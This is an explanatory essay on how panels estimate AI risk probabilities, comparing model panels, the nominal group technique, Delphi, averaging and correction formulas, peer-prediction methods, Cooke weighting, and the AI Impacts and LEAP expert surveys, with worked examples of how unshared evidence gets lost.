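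Different models may hold some unshared information because their training data differ. Each panel ran on a single model, so the two models never exchanged reasons, and the gap of 4.4 points after feedback doesn't show whether doing so would narrow it. A mixed panel would be a better test, although it would still lack information about unpublished results.

For the same reason, a model panel's estimates can closely match a human panel's even if the models lack the experts' knowledge. GPT-5.1's estimates were, on average, within 5 points of those from one of the pilot's two groups. The two sets of estimates may be similar because both were based on the same task descriptions.

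#### What model panels can do for a human one

Model panels are more useful for judging how much a piece of evidence matters once somebody has disclosed it. Their estimates depend strongly on the briefing. When Lorenz and Fritz had them predict how well various AI agents would score on Cybench, the correlation with the true scores was −0.22 if the briefing hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and 0.97 if it gave both. In a study of sea-level rise, adding ice-sheet measurements from after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%.

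Between the rounds of a human Delphi study, an organiser could run the model panel with all the experts' evidence in the briefing, then remove one item at a time and see which removals change the estimate. In the five-expert example, the estimate from a panel that weighed the evidence correctly would fall from 67% to 50% whenever she removed a private item. She should put items with a large effect at the top of the next round's feedback and ask a second expert to check them. The models may weigh an item badly, so she should use the results to guide what the experts examine, and the experts should still make the estimates.

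These panels can also help researchers find badly worded questions before experts spend time on them. The briefing for the ransomware study put the chance that a victim pays at 30% and the payment at $550,000. The question was about the amount when a victim does pay, but four of the five personas in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz noticed this in the models' reasoning and reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

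Agreement within a model panel is a poor measure of confidence, because feedback removes most of the little disagreement there was. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at the differences between models. If an organiser adds unpublished evidence to the briefing, such as one developer's confidential test result, she is sending it to another company unless she runs the model on her own computers. The expert who supplied the evidence may not have permission to share it that widely.

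## The nominal group technique

A Delphi panellist can leave out something she knows without anyone asking her about it. The nominal group technique makes this harder because the members sit in one room and the leader asks each of them in turn for an item. The group is called "nominal", meaning "in name only", because its members work separately for part of the meeting.

According to a factsheet from SSWM, a website on water and sanitation, Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the technique in 1968 to involve people in social planning. It usually produces a ranked list of ideas or priorities. A risk panel could use it to list evidence instead, but then the final vote becomes a problem.

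### From a silent list to a vote

*How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) lists four stages: silent generation, round robin, clarification and voting. *Nominal Group Technique* (Dunham, 1998) explains how to run them with five to nine people around a flip chart. It follows a 1975 handbook by Delbecq, Van de Ven and David Gustafson.

The leader reads out a question, and the members spend five minutes silently writing down ideas. This helps bring out evidence, because each member searches her memory before the conversation has settled on a subject. The wording of the question also matters. In the five-expert example, "Why do you doubt that the model can do this?" would probably produce five notes about the published test results, while "What do you know that bears on this, either way?" would let the experts include their private items.

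In the round robin, the leader takes one idea from each member in turn and writes it on the chart in that member's words. Nobody may debate the ideas yet. Members can pass and rejoin later, and they can add ideas prompted by someone else's.

Members also don't need to repeat an item that is already on the chart, which helps unshared evidence come out. Suppose each of the five experts has written down the published results and her own private item. The first expert reads out the published results. The other four cross them off and read out their private items, and the first expert adds hers on her next turn. After six turns, all six items are on the chart. In open discussion, the earlier sampling formula implies that all five private items could come up in as few as one meeting in 400.

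That comparison makes the round robin look better than it is, because it assumes that every expert wrote down her private item. Someone who doesn't recognise a fact as evidence, or isn't free to share it, will pass, and the others can't tell whether she had anything to add. The leader also has to keep going until every list is empty. If she stopped after one round in the example, the panel would miss one of the five private items.

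During clarification, the leader goes down the chart and invites questions about each item so that members understand it. If nine members contribute five different items each and the panel has an hour for this stage, each item gets only 80 seconds. Dunham's script also tells members that anyone can explain an item, not just the person who proposed it. This rule keeps ideas separate from personalities, but an unshared test result can be explained only by the member who knows it. The leader of a risk panel should ask that member to explain the result and say where it came from.

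To vote, each member privately picks the five most important items and scores them from 5 down to 1 on cards. The leader shuffles the cards and adds up the scores. Because the vote is private, a junior member can disagree with a senior one. The record includes the totals but not the reasons for them.

### Voting out the decisive item

One drawback listed in the SSWM factsheet is that members can vote out good ideas. An invented example shows how easily they can vote out unshared evidence.

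Five experts have put ten items on the chart and will keep the five with the highest scores. One item is the log of an unpublished test in which a model broke into a copy of a company network. Only expert E, a malware analyst, understands the log well enough to see how little help the model had.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark scores | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
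| Developer's safety report | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Outside red-team report | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Police figures on attacks | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Survey of security staff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 8 |
| Unpublished test log | – | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Four other items | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The log comes sixth and drops out. Suppose the odds that the model has the dangerous capability are 1 to 4 based on the other nine items, and the log has a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1 in favour. The panel should then estimate 80%, but without the log it estimates 20%. Expert E gave the log the most points she could, but an item that all five experts ranked fourth would have received twice as many.

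A panel can even lose all its private evidence this way. In the original five-expert example, suppose the chart lists the published results as five separate benchmarks, alongside the five private items. Each expert gives her own private item 5 points and divides the other 10 evenly among four of the benchmarks, with each expert leaving out a different one. Every benchmark then gets 10 points and every private item gets 5. The panel keeps only the five benchmarks, so its answer is 6%, lower than the 11% each expert would have given alone.

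Dunham describes an optional second round, in which the group discusses the items that scored highest in the first vote and then votes again. A risk panel should instead discuss any item that got a 5 from one person and nothing from anyone else. Better still, it could use the vote only to decide what to examine first and keep every item in the record. Members could then write down a likelihood ratio for each item to show how strong the evidence is and which way it points, since a vote for "important" doesn't show either.

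#### How discussion moves the vote

Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, tested a version of the technique with votes before and after the discussion. Two groups of students, 41 in the morning and 28 later in the day, listed ways to improve campus parking. In the second group, Burton chose the two ideas that stood fifth and sixth after the first vote and secretly asked two students to criticise them. The ideas fell to eighth and ninth. In the morning group, which had no planned criticism, the same two ideas had finished third and fifth.

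Across all the ideas, each minute of favourable discussion was associated with a gain of about 3.1 points, and each minute of criticism with a loss of about 4.7. This was one small experiment, and some of the criticism may have been sound. But the two students had been told to criticise, and the votes still moved. A member who sincerely criticises a colleague's test log without understanding it could do the same damage.

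Burton suggests that some groups might do best to drop the discussion. That may be right for a list of parking ideas, since everyone has experience with parking. But on a risk panel, the test log would be reduced to a few words on a flip chart, and expert E would have no chance to explain it.

### Counting ideas and estimating facts

Most of the technique's reputation comes from experiments in which nobody held decisive private evidence. *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978) reviews the early ones. Van de Ven and Delbecq's 1974 study compared nominal, Delphi and ordinary discussion groups on a job description for dormitory counsellors. Nominal and Delphi groups both produced more ideas than discussion groups, and nominal group members were the most satisfied. Seaver objects that neither measure has much to do with the quality of a group's judgement. The number of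 ideas does show whether people speak up, but a long list may still lack the decisive item.

When researchers test groups on estimating a fact, they often use a different procedure, in which members make private estimates before and after a discussion but don't list ideas or vote. *When oracles fail* calls this estimate-talk-estimate and credits it to a 1973 paper by Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster. Other researchers call it the nominal group technique. By that definition, the SaferAI pilot also used the technique, although its timetable had no separate round for reading out evidence.

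Gustafson and his co-authors asked people how much more likely someone of a given height was to be a man than a woman, which is a likelihood ratio. Some groups followed estimate-talk-estimate, some used Delphi, and some talked first and then estimated privately. In a fourth condition, people did not interact, and the researchers combined their estimates. Estimate-talk-estimate came closest to the true ratios and Delphi did worst. The groups that talked first differed from the estimate-talk-estimate groups only in making no private estimate before the discussion, so the result favours making one.

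According to Seaver, a later study by Gough (1975) also ranked nominal groups first, but by a small margin, and Fischer (1975) found virtually no difference between the methods. Fischer thought the scoring method explained much of the disagreement, because a large difference between likelihood ratios can be a small difference in probability. Odds of 50 to 1 and 100 to 1, for example, are probabilities of 98% and 99%. But such small differences can matter a great deal to a risk panel. Odds of 1 to 50 and 1 to 100 are probabilities of about 2% and 1%, so the expected damage is about twice as high in the first case.

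In Seaver's own experiment, ten groups of four people assessed probabilities in five ways: without interaction, by Delphi, by the nominal group technique, by giving reasons without open discussion, and by talking until they agreed. A simple average of the separate answers generally did as well as any of the procedures. Interaction made people's probabilities more extreme but less well calibrated, meaning they were further from how often the answers were right.

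Boje and Murnighan (1978) reported the least favourable result in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*. They gave 324 students two problems like Gustafson's and two from an almanac: the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills that weigh a pound. Members of nominal groups took turns reading out an estimate with one supporting fact or reason, briefly discussed what they had heard, and estimated again. The nominal groups' answers were less accurate than those of Delphi groups or the averages of people working alone, yet their members rated their method the most effective.

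This experiment did include some knowledge that only one member might have, as when students mentioned that they had taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank. Nobody could check what they said next, and hearing from everyone in turn doesn't help if the group believes the wrong person. Boje and Murnighan suspect that such claims raised the others' confidence even when the information was wrong.

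#### Four methods on the same questions

The broadest comparison is *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010). In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose final value depends on the right answer, so the price serves as the group's estimate. Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked them ten questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the US population was 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

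The nominal groups followed estimate-talk-estimate, except that members also agreed on joint answers before giving their final private estimates. The table shows each method's average error and how much the method improved on a plain average of the members' first estimates.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Improvement on averaging first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
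| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 | Not measured |

The four methods did not differ significantly in error, statistically, and only Delphi reliably beat the plain average. The nominal groups' small overall gain combines large effects in both directions. Compared with averaging, their error was 8.8 points smaller on a question about motor vehicle production and 5.0 points larger on one about households with computers.

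Graefe and Armstrong also asked eight experts beforehand how the methods would rank. None expected ordinary meetings to beat a structured method, but meetings were significantly more accurate than prediction markets on three of the ten questions, possibly because traders could see the price move but never learned why. Graefe and Armstrong count the 1982 published version of Boje and Murnighan's study as finding no difference between nominal groups and Delphi, so the poor result in the 1978 paper deserves less weight.

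Delbecq co-wrote both early studies that favoured his technique, and researchers without that connection have mostly found a smaller advantage or none. But Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. They expect structured methods to do much better when members have new and useful information to share, which is plausible but could not be tested in their experiment.

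### Taking turns with a hidden profile

Hidden profile experiments give members something new to tell each other, and some have structured the discussion. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a benefit from structured discussion, but they counted even a simple instruction to share information as structure, so we can't tell from their result how much turn-taking adds.

The 2006 advocacy experiment by Greitemeyer and his colleagues comes closer because members did take turns, though this didn't improve their decisions. But those turns were for making a case, so a member could repeat facts that everyone already had, whereas the round robin requires her to add something that isn't on the chart.

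Donovan's *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness* reports more success. In the experiment, 44 groups of four students ran an invented Hollywood studio, with some facts shared and others given to only one member. Groups that received the intervention shared more unshared information and made significantly better decisions. Donovan drew on earlier research and developed the intervention in three phases to find the most powerful techniques, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of turn-taking. The improvement came from the unshared information given to one particular member. Counting the private facts a group mentions wouldn't reveal that, and neither would a vote in which the other three members can outscore the one who knows.

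How well groups of language models do seems to depend on what each agent has to do with its turn. Agents that only had to speak in a fixed order did badly in the *Consilience* experiments, whereas agents that had to state relevant facts under Exchange-then-Decide did much better. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differed and people are not language models. But a leader who goes round the table asking "Anything to add?" is using something like the fixed-order version, and would probably learn more by asking each member for one fact that is not yet on the chart.

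## Independent estimates combined by formula

Independent elicitation has no discussion, so it protects an expert's first opinion better than the other formats do. But her private evidence can affect the panel's figure only through her own number, and averaging shrinks that effect.

### The case for keeping experts apart

An expert who answers alone can't defer to a senior colleague or to the majority, because she doesn't know what they think. The organisers also have a record of every first estimate. If a group gives them only an agreed figure, they can't tell whether five people reached it separately or four people followed the fifth.

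Some of the best evidence for keeping forecasters separate comes from Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that the more public information users looked at, the less weight they gave their private information. Their own forecasts improved, but the site's consensus got worse because it reflected less of what they knew privately. The researchers then worked with Estimize to restrict what randomly selected users could see about randomly selected stocks, and independent forecasts again produced a more accurate consensus. The site switched to a "blind" design in November 2015.

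Separate answers also let other people redo the analysis, which they couldn't do with a single figure agreed on by a committee. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Tom Adamczewski analysed the data from a large survey of AI researchers in a different way and published his code.

### What averaging does to private evidence

Suppose five experts start with even odds that a model has a dangerous capability. They have all read published results that count 4 to 1 against it, and one of them, the insider, has also seen an unpublished test that counts 16 to 1 in favour. The other four put the probability at 20%. The insider's odds are 16 to 4, so she puts it at 80%. This 80% is also the right answer for the panel, because she has seen all the evidence that any of them has.

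The mean of the five estimates is 32% and the median is 20%, so the mean loses most of her evidence and the median loses all of it. The median is also not necessarily much more accurate in general. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) compared the two in more than ten thousand forecasting contests between experts, and the median was closer to the truth in 50.4% of them. The study also found that individual forecasts did not scatter symmetrically around the true value, contrary to the usual explanation of why averaging works.

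Averaging fails here because it counts shared evidence once per expert. All five estimates use the published results, but only one uses the unpublished test. The geometric average of the odds doesn't help, since it gives 30%.

In the five-expert example, every expert estimates 11%, so the mean, the median and any weighted average are also 11%, although the right answer is 67%.

Some forecasters "extremise" an average, or push it further from 50%. They reason that each person has only part of the evidence, so someone who had all of it would be more confident. This works well if the experts share no evidence. If five experts each had only one piece of evidence, independent of the others' and counting 2 to 1 in favour, they would all say 67%. The right answer would be 32 to 1, or 97%, which is the result of raising the average odds to the fifth power.

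Extremising makes the five-expert example worse. Squaring the odds lowers the panel's estimate from 11% to 1.5%. That would be reasonable if each expert had found a separate reason for doubt, but they had all read the same results. Raising the odds to a higher power would not help, because extremising never moves an average across 50%.

### Counting shared evidence once

If the organiser knows how strong the shared evidence is, she can undo the double counting. This is easiest to see with logarithms, because we can add the logs of likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. Let *S* be the log likelihood ratio of the shared evidence. With even prior odds, which have a log of zero, each expert's log-odds are *S* plus the log likelihood ratio of the evidence only that expert has.

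Adding up the log-odds of *n* experts gives *n* × *S* plus all the private items. The right answer is *S* plus all the private items, so the sum contains *S* too many times, by *n* − 1. If the private items are independent of one another and of the shared evidence:

pooled log-odds = sum of the experts' log-odds − (n − 1) × S

The table gives odds as base-2 logs, so odds of 2 to 1 become 1, odds of 16 to 1 become 4, and odds against the claim become negative numbers.

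| | One insider | Five-expert example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' log-odds | −2, −2, −2, −2, +2 | −3, −3, −3, −3, −3 |
| Sum | −6 | −15 |
| *S* | −2 | −4 |
| (n − 1) × *S* | −8 | −16 |
| Pooled log-odds | +2 | +1 |
| Pooled odds | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Probability | 80% | 67% |

If the prior odds are not even, the experts share those too, and the organiser should add their log to *S*.

The formula gives the right answer in both examples without anyone meeting, but it is very sensitive to mistakes about *S*. If the published results really count 16 to 1 against the claim, but the organiser of the five-expert panel thinks they count 8 to 1, the formula gives 11%. If she thinks they count 32 to 1, it gives 97%. An error by a factor of two changes the pooled odds by a factor of 16 with five experts and 256 with nine.

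The formula also assumes that every item is known either to everyone or to one person, but real panels will have items that two or three members know. If the five private items are all versions of one rumour, the formula still gives 67%, when the right answer is 11%.

The experts' lists of evidence and likelihood ratios help to explain a disagreement, and the organiser can also use them to see which evidence the experts share. If an item appears on several lists, she can count it only once, provided she recognises it in different words.

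### Asking what the others will say

Two methods try to estimate the effect of shared evidence by asking one extra question. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the first in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask people to give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

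Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is large and famous, and they expect most others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer even if most people said yes. Prelec and his co-authors tested this method on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists had to diagnose, and the prices of artworks. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) builds people's predictions of others' answers into a statistical model.

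Suppose the panel with one insider is asked whether the model probably has the capability, and only the insider says yes. If the other four experts expect 10% of the panel to say yes, and the insider correctly expects 20%, the average prediction is 12%. The actual share is 20%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular, and it is right. But someone who said yes for no good reason would have produced the same result, because one vote on a panel of five adds 20 percentage points. The method can't select "yes" in the five-expert example, where nobody says it, because an answer with no votes can't be more popular than predicted.

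Pivoting works with numbers instead of votes, so it can pick up evidence that is too weak to change anyone's vote. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. The guesses depend mainly on what people think everybody knows, so a gap between the real average and the guessed one is a sign of private information. The simplest version, minimal pivoting, moves the average further in the direction of that gap:

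pivoted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess)

With one insider, all five experts would guess that the others average about 20%. The real average is 32%, so pivoting adds the 12-point difference and gives 44%. In the five-expert example, suppose each expert thinks the others know only the published results and guesses that they average 6%. The real average is 11%, so pivoting adds 5 points and gives 16%. Both adjustments go in the right direction but are much too small.

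| Method | One insider | Five-expert example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32% | 11% |
| Median | 20% | 11% |
| Mean with its odds squared | 18% | 1.5% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No |
| Minimal pivoting | 44% | 16% |
| Correction formula, *S* known | 80% | 67% |

Tests of pivoting have been encouraging. Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, one that controlled what information people shared and two that used real-world forecasts. Minimal pivoting could significantly outperform the plain average. But in forecasts about biased coins, Palley and Soll found that it helped most when the coin was close to fair and less when it nearly always landed the same way. Risk panels often estimate similarly extreme probabilities, such as the 0.3% in the 2025 biological risk study. Rilling's *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a more aggressive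 correction, which would bring the two examples closer to the right answer but also magnify the effect of bad guesses.

An organiser could also use the guesses to estimate *S*. A guess of 6% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 16, which is the strength of the published results, and the correction formula then gives 67%. But a guess of 8% would give 35%, and a guess of 4% would give 91%. Few people could predict their colleagues' answers that precisely, so the organiser would do better to treat a gap between guesses and estimates as a reason to ask the experts for evidence.

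### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they do on test questions from their own field. For each question, an expert gives three figures that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high.

The first part of her score measures calibration. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest figure about once, above her highest figure about once, and in each of the two ranges between them about nine times. For an overconfident expert, it might fall in each of the four ranges five times. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that someone whose figures were accurate would do at least that badly by luck, which is about 0.0001 for the overconfident expert. The second part rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the truth with a wide enough range. An expert's weight is the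 product of the two parts, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed data from 530 experts who had answered 580 test questions. They compared ways of getting one best estimate from a panel, starting with a plain average of the experts' middle figures. Combining the experts' full ranges and taking the middle of the result improved on that average by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights, so most of the gain came from using the ranges. They also shuffled experts randomly between panels and found that luck could not explain how much experts differed in skill.

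Cooke's method compares experts with the truth rather than with one another, as SaferAI's "coherence to consensus" measure does, so an informed outlier loses no weight for disagreeing. If the insider does well enough on the test questions to get three-quarters of the weight, the weighted average of her 80% and the others' 20% is 65%. She needs more than half the weight to bring the panel above 50%.

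Whether an informed expert gets much weight depends on why she is informed. Someone who tests AI models every week probably knows many recent results and should do well on test questions about them. Someone who happened to see one decisive test log may be no better than her colleagues on other questions. If she also gives ranges that are too narrow, the method could exclude her estimate and lose what she learned from the log. Organisers can reduce this risk by writing test questions that require the same kind of access as the real one, such as questions about evaluation results due for publication next month.

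### Separate groups instead of separate people

Organisers can also let small groups talk but keep the groups apart. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested this in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) with 5,180 people at a live event. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

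The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. Second answers to questions that nobody had discussed reduced the error by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the improvement. Navajas and colleagues could not reproduce the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a laboratory repeat of the experiment with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

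However, one or two group answers were no more accurate than the separate first answers of five or ten people. Discussion drew the members of each group closer together and pushed the groups further apart, so the benefit appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of several groups. A single panel may therefore gain no accuracy from discussion, and the SaferAI pilot's two groups are probably too few as well. An organiser with 20 experts might do better with four panels of five than with one large meeting.

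These were general-knowledge questions, and nobody had distributed the evidence in a way meant to mislead the groups. Averaging cancels the groups' errors only if they err in different directions. If four panels have all read the same misleading benchmark results and each fails to bring out its members' unshared information, all four estimates will be too low, and so will their average.

### Surveys of AI experts

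In the largest collections of expert opinion on AI, participants answer without conferring. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people. Participants estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, from folding laundry to finding and patching a security flaw, and how likely very good and very bad outcomes were. Each person gave estimates for only four of the tasks, so each task has around 250 answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

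One person's private evidence barely affects an average of 250 answers. Readers can see that outliers exist, because the paper plots a random sample of individual forecasts beside the average. It also reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But readers can rarely see why anyone gave an unusual answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, only a random subset of respondents got the open-ended questions.

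Question wording can matter more than the choice of formula. Grace and colleagues got an answer of 17 years away when they asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, but 34 years away when they named years and asked for probabilities.

#### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects far more of the reasoning. It began in June 2025 with monthly surveys of five or six questions, and 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Participants answer some questions with a probability and others with a low, middle and high estimate. They explain each forecast in writing, and the institute gives prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. In the first three surveys, experts wrote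 more than 460,000 words, an average of 92 per explanation.

The institute deliberately left out discussion because debate in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had mostly failed to resolve disagreements. Leaving it out is reasonable if people disagree about how to interpret the same evidence, but it also prevents a decisive fact in one expert's explanation from influencing anyone else's answer in that survey.

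LEAP usually reports the median, which hides outliers, but it also gives the range of the middle half of forecasts and quotes reasons for high and low ones. In 2025, for example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. One expert with a high forecast cited a press report that Google DeepMind had a 20-person team working discreetly on one of the problems. Some panel members work for DeepMind or its competitors and might have known how well such projects were going, but the median gave their forecasts no more weight than anyone else's.

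Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the same background information makes the forecasts less independent. In one case, the information was out of date. Participants read that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the same source put the figure at about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030. Any downward bias from the low starting figure would be shared across the forecasts, so averaging them could not correct it.

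People with inside knowledge are also less likely to answer. Staff of the leading AI developers made up 18% of the experts LEAP meant to represent but only 8% of those who responded. The institute gives their answers extra weight, raising their share to 16%. This corrects for the missing opinions if those who didn't respond think like those who did, but it can't supply a test result that only one of the absent experts had seen.

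In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also summarises the reasons behind high and low forecasts. Respondents forecast when a major government would first restrict the release of an AI model. Those who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later action argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action. The two groups seem to have agreed that restraint like Anthropic's had happened but disagreed about what it meant. A summary of reasons can still leave out a fact that only one person mentioned, as it can in a Delphi study.

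Even reasons included in the full report may not reach most readers. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that the institute's blog post about an earlier survey left out nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment runs the superforecaster programme and had an interest in how the post described its forecasters, but anyone can check the complaint because the institute published both the post and the report.

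#### When the outliers were closer

Forecasts of AI progress may be a real example of the panel with one insider. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

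Murphy and colleagues had presented the panel as free of the financial incentives that may colour company leaders' public statements. Those incentives are a good reason to discount the leaders' forecasts, but the leaders also see models months before anyone else. Their forecasts may have been better because they had private evidence, or because they are always optimistic and optimism happened to be right in this period. Readers can't tell which explanation is correct from a list of forecasts without reasons.

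LEAP could test for private evidence with little extra effort. It already asks experts in some questions to predict what share of the panel will hold a certain view in 2030. If it also asked them to guess the panel's current average answer, it would have the data needed for pivoting, and the institute could use gaps between the guesses and the answers to decide which explanations to read first.

The panel's independence may also fade with time. The institute publishes the results after each survey, and participants can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how it has begun to repeat old questions, starting with one about AI's impact on society by 2040. Experts who read the published reasons before answering again are in something close to a very slow Delphi study. They may learn a fact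 that only one participant knew, but they also see the median forecast before they reconsider.
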